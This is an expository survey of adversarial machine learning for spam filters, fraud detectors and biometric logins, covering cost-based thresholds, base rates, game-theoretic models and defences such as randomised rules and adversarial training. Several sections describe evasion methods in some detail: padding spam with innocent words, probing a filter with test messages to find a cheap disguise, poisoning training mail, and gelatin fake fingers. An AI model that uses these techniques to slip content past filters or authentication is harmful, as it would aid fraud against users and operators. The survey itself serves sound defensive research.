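# Designing spam, fraud and biometric classifiers against adversaries with economic incentives

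## Classifiers that someone gains by fooling

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or legitimate mail, card payments into fraudulent or honest, and fingerprints into the account holder's or somebody else's. Programmers build most classifiers with machine learning, by giving a learning algorithm many past cases with the right answers attached and letting it find the pattern. Few people want a program that reads postcodes off envelopes to fail, but some people want spam filters, fraud detectors and biometric logins to fail because these block something they want. Anyone who alters a classifier's input because a different decision would benefit them is a strategic adversary. Designing for strategic adversaries requires estimating what an alteration costs them and what they gain if it succeeds, so the subject draws on economics as well as statistics.

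### From features to a decision

Software reduces an email, a payment or a face to features, which are measurable properties recorded as numbers or yes/no values. It combines these features into a score. The system rejects inputs that score above a threshold and accepts the rest.

In a spam filter, the features are mostly words. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) describes the usual "bag of words" representation, which records which words a message contains, or how often, and ignores their order. Many filters combine the words using naive Bayes, a method that treats them as independent. Each word adds to the message's spam score the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so a word typical of sales pitches raises the score and a colleague's surname lowers it.

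A fraud detector might use the amount, the merchant, the hour and the distance from the cardholder's last purchase, and produce an estimated probability of fraud. A biometric login measures a fingerprint or face and computes how far the measurements lie from those the owner enrolled. (Vendors usually quote similarity, which is the same scale turned round.)

A false alarm blocks a legitimate message, payment or person, and a miss lets a harmful one through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In spam filtering the false alarm is usually worse, because a reader can quickly delete a stray advertisement but may never see a job offer sent to the junk folder. In payments the miss is usually worse, because a bank liable for fraud loses the whole amount, as Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. A miss at a biometric login lets a stranger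 into the account, whereas an owner who is refused can try again or type a password. Draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST also tightened the limit on misses, cutting the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. That rate covers strangers who present their own finger or face, and doesn't measure how often the system accepts a copy of the owner's.

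The costs of the two errors fix where the threshold should sit. Let p be the probability that an input is harmful, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Blocking costs (1 − p) × C_fa on average, and letting the input through costs p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If losing a legitimate email is 99 times as bad as reading a spam, the filter should block an email only when the probability that it is spam is above 0.99. A login should refuse anyone whose probability of being an impostor is above 0.01 if admitting an impostor is 99 times as bad as turning away the owner.

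The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan's general version drops that assumption. In his card example, the bank earns 2% on an honest payment it approves and loses the full amount of a fraud it approves. Refusing an honest customer costs it $20, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20 because the refusal may prevent further fraud. For a payment of x dollars, a false alarm therefore costs 20 + 0.02x and a miss costs 20 + x. The fraud probability above which the bank should refuse is about 15% for a $100 payment and just under 4% for a $1,000 one, so it should refuse a $1,000 payment that is 95% likely to be honest.

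All this requires p to be a real probability, but classifier scores often are not. Elkan notes that naive Bayes pushes its estimates towards 0 or 1 but tends to rank cases correctly. He recommends choosing the cut-off by testing on data.

### Why most blocked payments are honest

Harmful inputs are rare in many of these settings, so most alarms can be false even when the classifier is accurate. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, warn that false-alarm rates that seem small, such as 1% or even 0.1%, still overwhelm the people who must respond. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector blocks 99% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million payments, it blocks 990 of the 1,000 fraudulent ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones, so 91% of the blocked payments are honest. Cárdenas and Baras call this share the Bayesian false alarm rate.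 They recommend plotting it against the detection rate at several assumed levels of attack, because the true level is uncertain.

Recorded fraud is rarer still. Euro-area card fraud was 0.016% of payments, or 1 in 6,250, in the first half of 2025, according to Central Bank of Cyprus figures in Cyprus Mail's *Fraudsters target high-value credit transfers in Cyprus as losses double* (2026). At that rate, the same detector would block about 63 honest payments for every fraud. For the first half of 2026, the Bank of Greece counted one fraudulent card transaction in about 9,300, according to Newsbeast's *Μειώθηκαν οι απάτες με κάρτες*. That rate would mean 94 honest payments blocked for every fraud. These official statistics count frauds that went through, so the rate among the attempted payments a detector screens must be higher.

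A bank can be right to block a payment that is probably honest. In the 1-in-1,000 case, a flagged payment has a 9% chance of being fraudulent. Under Elkan's illustrative costs, that is enough to justify refusing any payment above roughly $230. The bank does better to approve smaller ones.

Attackers can also change the base rate. Cárdenas and Baras work through a case in which attackers cannot disguise their attacks and choose only how often to attack. The detector catches 75% of attacks but raises false alarms on half of normal events. An operator who acts on four in five alarms and ignores the rest will be wrong 40% of the time, however often attacks occur, and no other policy has a lower worst-case error rate. An error rate measured at one assumed frequency of attack may not hold if attackers change that frequency.

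### Data that change because of the classifier

The standard way to judge a classifier is to train it on some past cases and count its errors on others. This count reliably predicts future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption and note that anyone who controls part of the data can easily break it. Fawcett (2004) had already complained in *“In vivo” spam filtering* that researchers generally treated spam as a static problem of sorting texts.

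Data also change when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Slang changes, shoppers spend more in December, and engineers handle such drift by retraining on recent cases. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explain in *Adversarial Classification* that this falls short against an adversary because methods for drift account for changes over time but not for changes that depend on the classifier. Under ordinary drift, a feature that separated the classes well last month will probably still work fairly well this month, whereas an adversary gains most by changing the features that separate the classes best.

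*Adversarial classification* (2018), a later work that builds on the paper by Dalvi and colleagues, points out that fraudsters who find that one huge transaction attracts attention can switch to smaller, more frequent ones. Under Elkan's costs, these smaller payments are the ones on which a bank should be most lenient. Fraudsters also adapt to defences other than classifiers. The European Union's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), reported that strong customer authentication, which requires payers to prove their identity in two ways, still works against the frauds it was meant to stop. Meanwhile, criminals have turned more to manipulating payers into sending the money themselves.

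Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. For example, a spammer can leave the sales pitch alone and add innocent words with negative weights until the message's total score drops below the filter's threshold. This is usually called the good word attack, a name that comes from Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Other evasions bypass the classifier's features altogether. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, recount how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside images, where word-based filters could not read it. Filter makers added software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with noise.

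Poisoning corrupts the data used to train or update a classifier. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first mails out a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks at single words cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns that the harmless message is legitimate, it will let the spam through. The trick works only if the filter retrains on the harmless message before the campaign starts, and it is harder to make strongly spam-like words seem legitimate this way. Poisoning can also cause false alarms. Nelson, Joseph and colleagues showed that someone who controls 1% of the training messages of SpamBayes, an open-source filter, can make it useless by causing it to discard ordinary mail. What filter developers called "Bayesian poisoning" was often word-stuffing, which is a form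 of evasion.

Defending against one of the two threats can increase exposure to the other. Frequent retraining is the natural answer to evasion, but *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) points out that a system that keeps learning gives an adversary a continuing opportunity to steer it, and that gradual manipulation may be hard to detect.

### Attackers and evaders

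Strategic adversaries have different goals. Attackers, such as spammers, fraudsters and impostors trying to log in, seek money or access. Evaders want to avoid being recognised or labelled, whether for privacy, for access or to escape a watch-list.

To fool a face recognition system, an impostor needs something that resembles one particular person, while someone avoiding a watch-list only needs to disguise their own face enough that the system matches them to nobody on the list. A stricter matching rule keeps out more impostors but misses more people evading the watch-list.

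Attackers and evaders also have different payoffs. An attacker mostly gains money, which a designer can try to estimate, and a rational attacker gives up when attacks stop being profitable. An evader may be protecting their liberty or may simply dislike being watched, and can persist when a business would give up. An evader's success also doesn't always harm the operator. Cárdenas and Baras note that even for spammers, the profit from a delivered message need not equal the nuisance to the recipient.

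A designer can ignore these differences and assume an adversary who wants whatever hurts the classifier most. The classifier will do at least as well against anyone with the same capabilities but a different aim. This assumption is pessimistic, and may lead to a system too restrictive to use. Modelling the adversary's real payoff avoids that, but the resulting estimate of the classifier's performance may not hold if the designer has guessed the payoff wrong.

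Either way the assumptions belong on paper, in a threat model. Biggio and Roli divide it into four parts:

- The goal covers what the adversary wants to happen and to whom: a miss, a wave of false alarms that makes the system unusable, or the extraction of private information.
- Knowledge ranges from complete access to the training data, features and algorithm down to the bare ability to submit inputs and observe the outcome. Biggio and Roli doubt that it ever reaches zero, since anybody attacking a face recogniser knows at least that it works on images of faces.
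- Capability means which data the adversary can alter, and within what limits. A spammer's message must still sell the product.
- The strategy is the best use of the first three, which Biggio and Roli write as an optimisation problem: of all the changes open to the adversary, find the one that best serves the goal.

### When an attack pays

An adversary who is after money profits on average when the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost of the attempt, including expected penalties. For example, a fraudster might spend $9 per attempt on stolen card details and labour, and run a 1% risk of losing $100 when a bank freezes an account. Each attempt then costs $10 on average. If a successful purchase brings in $200, the fraudster breaks even when 1 attempt in 20 succeeds. At a 10% success rate, each attempt earns an average of $10. At 4%, each loses an average of $2, so a detector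 that stops 96% of attempts makes the fraud unprofitable even though it misses the other 4%.

A traditional security analysis assumes one defender and one attacker who keeps trying until something works, so the defender must block everything. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research objects that this cannot describe two billion internet users, because there are far fewer than two billion attackers. Criminals who work at scale must profit on average across all attempts, including failures, and their costs include finding victims and turning access into cash.

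Criminals looking for victims face the same base-rate problem as defenders looking for attacks. If 1 person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack and the criminal needs 1 success in 20 attempts, the criminal needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else, and few such signs exist. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of pet names. Knowing a dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

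An attack that takes too much effort to use against one person can be worthwhile against many people who share a defence. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a search for words that would get a spam past one user's filter. It took 10,000 test messages, each with a hidden remote image that notified the sender if the recipient's software loaded it. That is too much work to advertise to one person, but Wittel and Wu thought a similar attack might be worthwhile against a large group behind a single filter configuration. Switching off remote images prevents this search because the sender no longer gets feedback.

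Part of Herley's argument is out of date. He counted individually researched phishing and labour-intensive persuasion among the attacks that do not scale, because each victim took a criminal's time. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* (2026), a summary of the European Payments Council's 2026 review, describes criminals using generative AI to personalise phishing, get past language barriers and impersonate bank staff on an industrial scale. The inequality still holds, but a designer should now assume a much lower cost per attempt for any attack that consists mainly of talking to people.

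### Early history

Biggio and Roli trace the study of attacks on classifiers to at least a decade before 2014, the year many accounts give as its start because researchers then drew wide attention to how easily image-recognising neural networks can be fooled. In 2002 Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, made artificial fingers from cheap gelatin, using moulds taken from live fingers or from prints left on glass, and 11 fingerprint devices accepted them at very high rates. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer, in which each change to a message reduces the spammer's gain. The same year Wittel and Wu produced 1,000 variants of one short spam, each padded with 100 common English words. SpamBayes passed 943 of them as legitimate and marked the other 57 "unsure", while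 a second filter, CRM114, let none through. Wittel and Wu acknowledged that one message and two filters make a small test, but it showed that the same trick can defeat one filter and fail against another. Barreno and colleagues organised the known attacks into a first broad taxonomy in 2006 and refined it in 2010. They sorted attacks by whether the adversary influences training or only probes the finished classifier, whether the aim is to slip something through or to make the system unusable, and whether the target is one particular input or any that will serve.

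## Game models of an attacker who pays for each change

To predict which of the possible attacks an attacker will use, a designer needs a model that includes the cost of each change and the value of success. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) introduced the first such model for classifiers, and much of the later work relaxes one of its assumptions or replaces its cost function.

### Two payoffs and a price list

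The players are a spammer and the operator of a filter. A message x has a true class y, spam or legitimate. Before sending a spam x, the spammer can turn it into another message A(x), but has no control over legitimate mail. The filter returns a decision on whatever arrives. Each player tries to maximise an average over all mail:

Spammer: average of U_A(decision, y) − W(x, A(x))

Operator: average of U_C(decision, y) − Σ V_i

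U_A is the spammer's payoff from each outcome, which is positive when a spam arrives and zero or negative when the filter blocks it. W is the manipulation cost, the sum of a cost W_i for each feature the spammer changes. These costs can include lost sales, as when a spammer deletes the product's name. U_C gives the operator's costs and benefits from right and wrong decisions, much as in Elkan's formula. V_i is the cost of measuring feature i, which is negligible for words in an email but large in counter-terrorism, where a measurement can require staff and expensive equipment.

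A disguised spam is still spam in this model. (A borrower who pays off a debt to pass a credit check changes the truth along with the record, and needs a different model.)

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists if each change either costs one unit or is impossible. In general, though, computing one is intractable because the number of strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Equilibrium theory also gives no guidance against an opponent who plays badly. Dalvi and colleagues therefore have the players take turns: the operator starts with an ordinary filter, the spammer makes the best response to it, and the operator then responds to the spammer.

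### The cheapest disguise

The ordinary filter is naive Bayes, whose word scores are called log-odds. The gap is the amount by which a message's total exceeds the threshold. A spammer needs changes that together lower the score by at least the gap, and wants the cheapest set that does so. This is an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers:

minimise Σ W_i(x_i, x_i′) × δ(i, x_i′)

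subject to Σ ΔLO(i, x_i′) × δ(i, x_i′) ≥ gap(x)

Here δ is 1 if the spammer changes feature i to the value x_i′ and 0 otherwise, with at most one new value per feature. ΔLO is how much that change lowers the score. The spammer edits a message only if the cheapest disguise costs less than the difference in value between a delivered spam and a blocked one.

Suppose a message scores 3.0 log-odds above a filter's threshold, and the spammer can add three harmless words that lower the score by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, at a cost of one unit each. The best two lower it by only 2.2, so the spammer needs all three, which lower it by 3.1 and cost 3 units. A spammer who gains 20 units from a delivered message adds the words and keeps 17, but one who gains only 2 would lose by adding them, so the ordinary filter is enough to block the message. This example applies the break-even condition to a single email,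 assuming that the message is certain to be delivered once its score falls below the threshold.

Dalvi and colleagues also give a quick test for when a spammer cannot profit from changing a message. In the example, a spammer with 2 units to gain would need to lower the score by 3.0 ÷ 2 = 1.5 per unit spent. No word lowers it by more than 1.2 per unit, so no combination of words is profitable.

The integer programme is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, but this protects the operator very little. If the log-odds are rounded to a grid, dynamic programming, a standard method, can find the answer to any precision. If every added word costs the same, the spammer can add words in order of how innocent they look.

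### Counting the spam behind a message

The operator's response changes a single quantity. Legitimate senders haven't changed anything, so the probability of a message among legitimate mail stays as it was. Among spam, the probability of seeing a message x′ becomes

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The sum covers each original message for which x′ is the cheapest disguise and is worth its cost. It also includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered.

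The example message arrives with the sales pitch and all three harmless words. If no other words are available, a spammer with 20 units to gain could have made it from seven originals: the bare pitch, the pitch with any one of the words, or the pitch with any two. The eighth possibility is a spam that contained all three words from the start. Under naive Bayes, the eight probabilities add up to the probability of the pitch regardless of which of the three words accompany it. The words therefore no longer help the spammer, and they even count against the message because few legitimate emails contain all three. If each word appears in a tenth of legitimate mail, then under naive Bayes only one legitimate message in a thousand has all of them.

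Enumerating every original can take exponential time. Dalvi and colleagues used a lower bound that counts only originals differing from x′ in one feature, and found that it worked well and took under 5 milliseconds per email.

The same sum gives zero probability under spam to any message that the ordinary filter would block and that a spammer could have disguised at a profit, because a rational spammer would never have sent it undisguised. The aware filter therefore delivers it. This reduces false alarms, because legitimate senders don't disguise their mail, but it also lets through such messages from careless spammers.

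### The Ling-Spam test

Ling-Spam is a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams that the list received. Dalvi and colleagues trained on nine-tenths of it and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had served as the test set. A delivered spam was worth 20 units to the simulated spammer. In one version, each added word cost 1 unit, and in another, each added character cost 0.1. In a third, the spammer could only swap words for synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at 1 unit per swap. The filter's operator earned 1 unit for each correct decision, lost 1 for each missed spam, and lost 10 for each legitimate message classified as spam.

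| Attack | Spam missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Swapping synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter raised 2 false alarms throughout. The aware filter raised 1 against synonym swaps and none against added words. Raising the false-alarm penalty to 1,000 increased misses before any attack to 165, and the aware filter then missed 164 when the attacker added words.

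The aware filter undid the damage from padding but not from synonyms. Against synonyms it missed 34% of the spam, compared with 20% for the ordinary filter before any attack. This is probably because padding leaves the sales pitch intact, while swapping in synonyms removes some of the evidence that the message is spam.

These results overstate how well the defence would work. The simulated spammer planned its disguises against the ordinary filter and had not yet reacted to the aware one. The prices and payoffs were invented, and the aware filter used exactly the same values as the spammer.

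Dalvi and colleagues then ran the game for further rounds. In each round the spammer fitted a fresh naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and used it to plan the next disguises. The word-adding game never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values, because the most innocent-looking words went in and out of use. Once the spammer padded messages with these words, they became common in spam and the next model no longer rated them as innocent, so the spammer switched to others. The original words then disappeared from spam, looked innocent again, and became worth using in the following round. The aware filter still beat naive Bayes in every round.

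### Wrong prices and dirty data

Dalvi and colleagues assume that both players know all the prices, payoffs and the filter's weights. They accept that this is unlikely, but think each side can usually make a rough guess about the other.

In the three-word example, suppose the operator believes that a delivered spam is worth 2 units to the spammer, when it is actually worth 4. The spammer pays 3 units for the full disguise. The operator leaves the bare pitch out of the sum because it assumes the spammer would not pay 3 units to gain 2. If harmless words are rare in spam, the bare pitch is by far the most common original, so the disguised message may well get through.

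Now suppose the operator believes the value is 4 when it is actually 2. The spammer sends the bare pitch because disguising it isn't profitable. The filter gives an undisguised pitch zero probability of being spam and delivers it, although the ordinary filter would have blocked it. Overestimating the attacker can therefore do more harm than ignoring them. An operator could avoid this by assuming that some spam always arrives undisguised, though this would cause a few more false alarms.

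The model also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008), in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, consider this realistic for spam filters trained offline on a controlled collection, but not for some intrusion detectors that keep learning from live traffic. A spam filter that updates itself on incoming mail can be poisoned in the same way. Even the repeated game on Ling-Spam breaks the assumption, because each new model learns from mail that the spammer has altered and the previous filter has labelled.

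### How many test messages a cheap disguise takes

Because real spammers can't read a filter's weights, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies what an attacker can learn by submitting test messages. The attacker starts with one blocked message, one delivered message and the cost of each change, and can submit any message and see whether the filter blocks it. The attack succeeds if it finds a delivered message that costs little more than the cheapest possible one, without needing exponentially more tests as the number of features grows.

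An attacker can use a simple procedure to find a low-cost disguise against a linear filter with continuous features. The attacker changes a blocked message one feature at a time to match a delivered one until the decision flips, which identifies a feature that matters. Repeatedly halving the last change locates the boundary. Starting close to the boundary, the attacker then changes each of the other features until the decision flips, and the size of the change needed reveals that feature's relative weight. If costs rise in proportion to the size of a change, the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek prove that this procedure finds a disguise whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the minimum.

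Yes/no features, such as the presence of a word, are harder. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, but the attacker doesn't need the answer. The attacker starts from the delivered message and tries undoing its differences from the ideal sales pitch one at a time, or replacing two differences with one, and keeps each change if the message still gets through. When no further change works, the disguise costs at most twice the minimum, provided that all words cost the same.

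Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters that used common linear classifiers, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. Over half of the disguises cost within 17% of the minimum, and none cost more than 50% above it. With lists of 1,000 words, the median number of tests ranged from 9,000 to 25,000. With a 23,000-word dictionary, it was 119,000 for maximum entropy and 261,000 for naive Bayes, and one search took almost 6.5 million. The typical disguise changed 10 to 12 words against maximum entropy and 23 to 34 against naive Bayes, whose weights were spread more evenly across words. These figures leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum-entropy runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the decision.

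Lowd and Meek's cost function covers only the final message, not the tests. For a campaign of a million messages, 25,000 tests add just 2.5% to the number sent. They point out that domain knowledge can also considerably reduce the number of tests. They leave open whether what an attacker learns about a filter is still useful after the filter is retrained.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can copy it efficiently, so in theory choosing a more complicated classifier does not prevent copying. The attacker can train on the classifier's decisions, which a classifier of the same type can fit perfectly because the original does. A learning algorithm that can handle the defender's messier data will therefore also recover the original. The proof assumes plentiful data.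 In tests on the Enron email collection, copying worked better against a support vector machine, the stronger of the two classifiers tried, than against naive Bayes.

### Training a filter that has to commit first

An operator usually puts a filter into service before spammers react to it. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, build this order into training. In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, commits to a move, and the follower sees it and responds. Here the leader chooses the filter's weights w, and the follower changes each message x_i into ẋ_i:

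Operator: choose w to minimise the filter's loss on the changed messages ẋ_i, plus a penalty on large weights

Sender: given w, choose the ẋ_i to minimise the sender's loss, plus ρ × half the average squared distance between ẋ_i and x_i

The number ρ sets the price of change. If several responses suit the sender equally well, the operator prepares for the most damaging one.

Brückner and Scheffer preferred this model to the usual alternatives, minimax and Nash models. In a minimax model, the sender wants whatever hurts the filter most, which is often "overly pessimistic" because a fraudster's profit does not equal the email provider's loss. In a Nash model, both players move at once, and the operator is protected only if the sender is rational, has no information about the filter, and faces a game with a single equilibrium. A spammer who can send test messages can learn about the filter,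 which violates the second condition.

In the simplest version of the game, the sender's loss is just the message's spam score. The sender's best response is then to shift every message by the same amount in the direction that lowers the score. Training against that response is equivalent to training a known variant of the support vector machine, a method that places the boundary with a margin on each side. The variant requires a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail, and the difference grows as the sender's penalty for changing a message falls.

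Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on real mail from later dates instead of simulated attacks. They repeatedly drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the 4,000 oldest in each of four collections, trained on these, and tested on all the later mail. Their best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It beat a minimax version of the game 48 times and lost 9 times, but it beat the Nash model only 16 times and lost 14. On a collection gathered over a very short period, the game models had little advantage over ordinary logistic regression, and on the one collection where the number of training emails varied, their lead shrank as that number grew. This is better evidence than the Ling-Spam test because real spammers wrote the later spam, but it can't separate their deliberate adaptation from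 ordinary drift.

As expected, the simulated sender made fewer changes to spam as the penalty for each change, ρ, increased. It made about 15 additions and 18 deletions per spam at ρ = 4, and fewer than one of each at ρ = 1,024. Legitimate messages hardly changed even at the lowest penalty, since their senders and the operator both want them delivered.

Problems with one optimisation nested inside another are generally NP-hard, so researchers have concentrated on special cases. If both players have squared losses, the game reduces to a least-squares problem on the surface of a sphere, and *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast algorithm that finds the best solution overall. This reduction relies on measuring the attacker's cost by squared distance, which suits spam poorly. Ten changes of size 0.1 cost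 a tenth as much in total as one change of size 1, but a spammer can't add a tenth of a word to an email.

The follower in these games also optimises perfectly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces the follower's payoff with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and odds, and leaves the leader's problem otherwise unchanged. Finding out whether spammers and fraudsters optimise at all would require records from deployed systems.

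### Hiding the rule

If knowing the filter helps the attacker, the operator can try to keep it secret. Biggio and colleagues use the model of Dalvi and colleagues, but have the operator choose the decision rule at random and hide the choice from the attacker.

In one example, a delivered message is worth 5 units to a spammer. Disguising it costs 3 units if it only has to get past a lenient rule and 6 if it has to get past a strict one. A spammer who knows that the lenient rule is in force disguises the message and nets 2, while one who knows that the strict rule is in force doesn't disguise it. If the rules are equally likely and the spammer can't tell which applies, the 3-unit disguise brings in 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 on average, and the 6-unit disguise, which gets past either rule, brings in 5 − 6 = −1. The spammer does best by leaving the message undisguised, so the filter blocks it even when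 the lenient rule is in force.

Biggio and colleagues then tested the idea with SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up scores from hundreds of separate rules. They computed 100 alternative sets of weights for 619 rules and gave the simulated spammer all 100. Without any attack, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. It missed 19.55% when the spammer knew which set was in use and 11.21% when the spammer knew only that each was equally likely. False alarms stayed at 0.69%. Keeping the random choice secret therefore prevented almost half of the extra misses. The simulated spammer lowered rule scores directly, at a cost equal to the reduction, so the test didn't require writing an email that would produce the lower scores.

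Randomising reduces accuracy because the operator sometimes uses a worse classifier. Vorobeychik and Li analyse a choice between two classifiers. Suppose one is wrong on 2% of messages and the other on 4%, and they disagree on 5%. Choosing between them with equal probability raises the operator's error rate from 2% to 3%. An attacker who copies either classifier will wrongly predict the decision on 2.5% of messages. Two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so randomising conceals less as they become more accurate.

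In nearly all the cases studied, the best policy was one of two extremes. The operator should switch evenly between the classifiers if attacks are highly targeted, and should usually use only the better one if attacks are indiscriminate. Most spam is indiscriminate, so this result is hard to reconcile with the SpamAssassin test. The price of changes may explain the difference, because uncertainty deters a spammer who pays for every disguise, as in the example with the two rules, much more than one whose attacks cost nothing.

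The effect of randomizing the rule depends on when the attacker learns which rule was drawn. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), the operator draws a rule at random and reveals it before the subject responds. The subject can then tailor the response to that rule, so the deterrent in Biggio and colleagues' example disappears.

### Free inside a budget, impossible outside it

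Work on image classifiers mostly uses a model that appears to have no costs in it. In adversarial training, the designer replaces each training example with the most damaging version of it within a fixed distance ε and trains on that. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, set out how this follows from a game with costs:

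choose the classifier to minimise, and the altered data to maximise: loss on the altered data − cost of altering them

Suppose a change costs the attacker nothing if it moves the example by at most ε, and an infinite amount if it moves the example further. The attacker then always makes the most damaging change within ε, which is exactly what adversarial training prepares for.

When a single budget, ε, replaces the price list, the break-even condition no longer matters. The spammer in the earlier example adds all three words if the budget is three, whether a delivered message is worth 20 units or 2, but can't get the message through with a budget of two, whatever it is worth.

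Adversarial training also simplifies the attacker's payoff by treating any classifier error as a gain. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) shows that this amounts to defending against every possible set of attacker preferences at once. Real preferences are usually narrower. Sellers in an online market want their products to look better, never worse, and a spammer has no reason to get other people's mail blocked.

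Defending against every possible attacker preference reduces accuracy. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained one network normally and another adversarially on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The first classified 93.1% of unaltered images correctly and the second only 79.8%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.5% against the worst-case attacker it was built for, and averaged 69.9% against attackers who gained from only one particular wrong label per class. Much of its training therefore guarded against attacks that these more limited attackers had no reason to make. Ehrenberg and colleagues propose training against a limited set of plausible preferences. A smaller set preserves more accuracy on unaltered inputs, but the defence may fail if the attacker's real preferences lie outside that set.

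### Attackers who would send gibberish

A worst-case attacker can also make changes that would defeat a real attacker's purpose. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) object that an unrestricted model may turn a spam email into nonsense or a perfect copy of a legitimate email. Either message would get past the filter but fail to sell the spammer's product. Training a filter on such unrealistic messages makes it less accurate on real attacks.

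They illustrate this with a phishing email warning that the reader's account "has been compromised". BERT, a Google language model, turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and two texts whose vectors point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. A light rewording that kept the message evaded a simple filter and had a similarity of 0.992 to the original. A string of random letters had a similarity of only 0.735 but evaded the filter by a wider margin, so an attacker who cared only about the filter's score would send the random letters.

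Benfield and colleagues restrict the attacker in two ways. Each altered message must keep a chosen minimum similarity to its original, and the attacker can change only a chosen number of the training messages. They used one collection of spam and legitimate email and another of fake and genuine Amazon reviews, training on the oldest 2,000 items in each and testing on later years. The restricted model beat a classifier trained without an attacker in every test period of both collections. Its advantage over an unrestricted version was smaller, but its results varied much less across random starting points than that version's did.

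Giving the simulated attacker too much freedom lowered performance. The loosest of the three similarity limits tried consistently gave the worst median results. The best number of messages to let the attacker control was less clear, since ten gave the best results in 2001 and 2006 but the worst in 2002 and 2003. The main comparison with the ordinary classifier uses the best settings for each test year, which an operator could not have known in advance.

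The similarity limit is still a budget. It allows any rewording above the limit without penalty and rules out any below it, so in the model a spammer who stands to gain almost nothing edits as thoroughly as one who stands to gain a lot. Benfield and colleagues exclude impossible attacks, but not attacks that are possible but unprofitable.

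## Models of people who change their own data to win a decision

The operator of a spam filter never wants spam delivered, but a lender wants to lend to many of its applicants, and some of those who adjust their records to satisfy its rule are already good borrowers. Strategic classification is the study of such cases, in which people change their own features to get a better decision from a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model. In its opening example, the number of books in the parents' home predicts a child's success at school, but if a school selected pupils by this number, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

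### A rule that everyone can read

The institution publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and both sides know the cost function.

Person: choose x′ to maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Institution: choose f to maximise the share of people for whom f(x′) matches the true class of x

A person gains 2 from being accepted instead of rejected, so they change their data only if they can reach an accepted position at a cost below 2. The institution commits to its classifier first and anticipates this response, which makes the model a Stackelberg game. Unlike in the 2004 spam game, both sides can gain from the same decision, as when a good student enters a good college.

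Suppose a lender's applicants repay if their original score is 10 or more and default otherwise. Raising a score costs 1 per point, and being accepted is worth 2 to each applicant. If the threshold is 10, everyone who starts between 8 and 10 moves up to it. With 100 applicants in each one-point band from 6 to 14, the lender accepts 600 people, of whom 200 will default. If the lender raises the threshold to 12, only people who start above 10 find it worthwhile to reach it, so the lender accepts exactly the 400 who will repay. However, the 200 good borrowers who start between 10 and 12 now pay an average of 1 each to be accepted, and they paid nothing when the threshold was 10.

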